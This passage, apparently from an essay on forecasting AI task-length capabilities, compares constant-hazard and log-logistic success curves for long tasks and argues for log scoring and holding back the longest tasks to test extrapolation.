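| 5.9% | 0.0035 | 0.89 | 0.061 | 2.8 |

If the solver fails, the 0.0015% forecast gets the best score, but the failure is very weak evidence for it, because failure is only 6% more likely under the constant hazard than under the log-logistic curve. A success would be far more informative, since it is almost four thousand times as likely under the log-logistic curve. The Brier score barely reflects this difference, so the log score is better for events this unlikely.

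A forecaster can learn sooner by also publishing predictions for the 16-hour test, because its results will be available long before anyone finishes a 64-hour project. The equal average gives a 15.5% success rate on the 16-hour tasks and a 24% chance of no wins in ten.

The best check is to apply the same method to many targets whose outcomes are already known. Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves using proper scoring rules on results they had held back from the fit. To test extrapolation, a forecaster should hold back the longest tasks. METR's earlier suite reached about 30 hours, so the forecaster could fit the three curves to tasks of up to two hours, predict the longest ones, and score the predictions for every AI system. That jump is roughly as large as the sixteenfold one from four hours to 64. The scores wouldn't be independent, because the systems share the same few long tasks,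 but they would be a better basis for weighting the three curves than assuming all three are equally likely.
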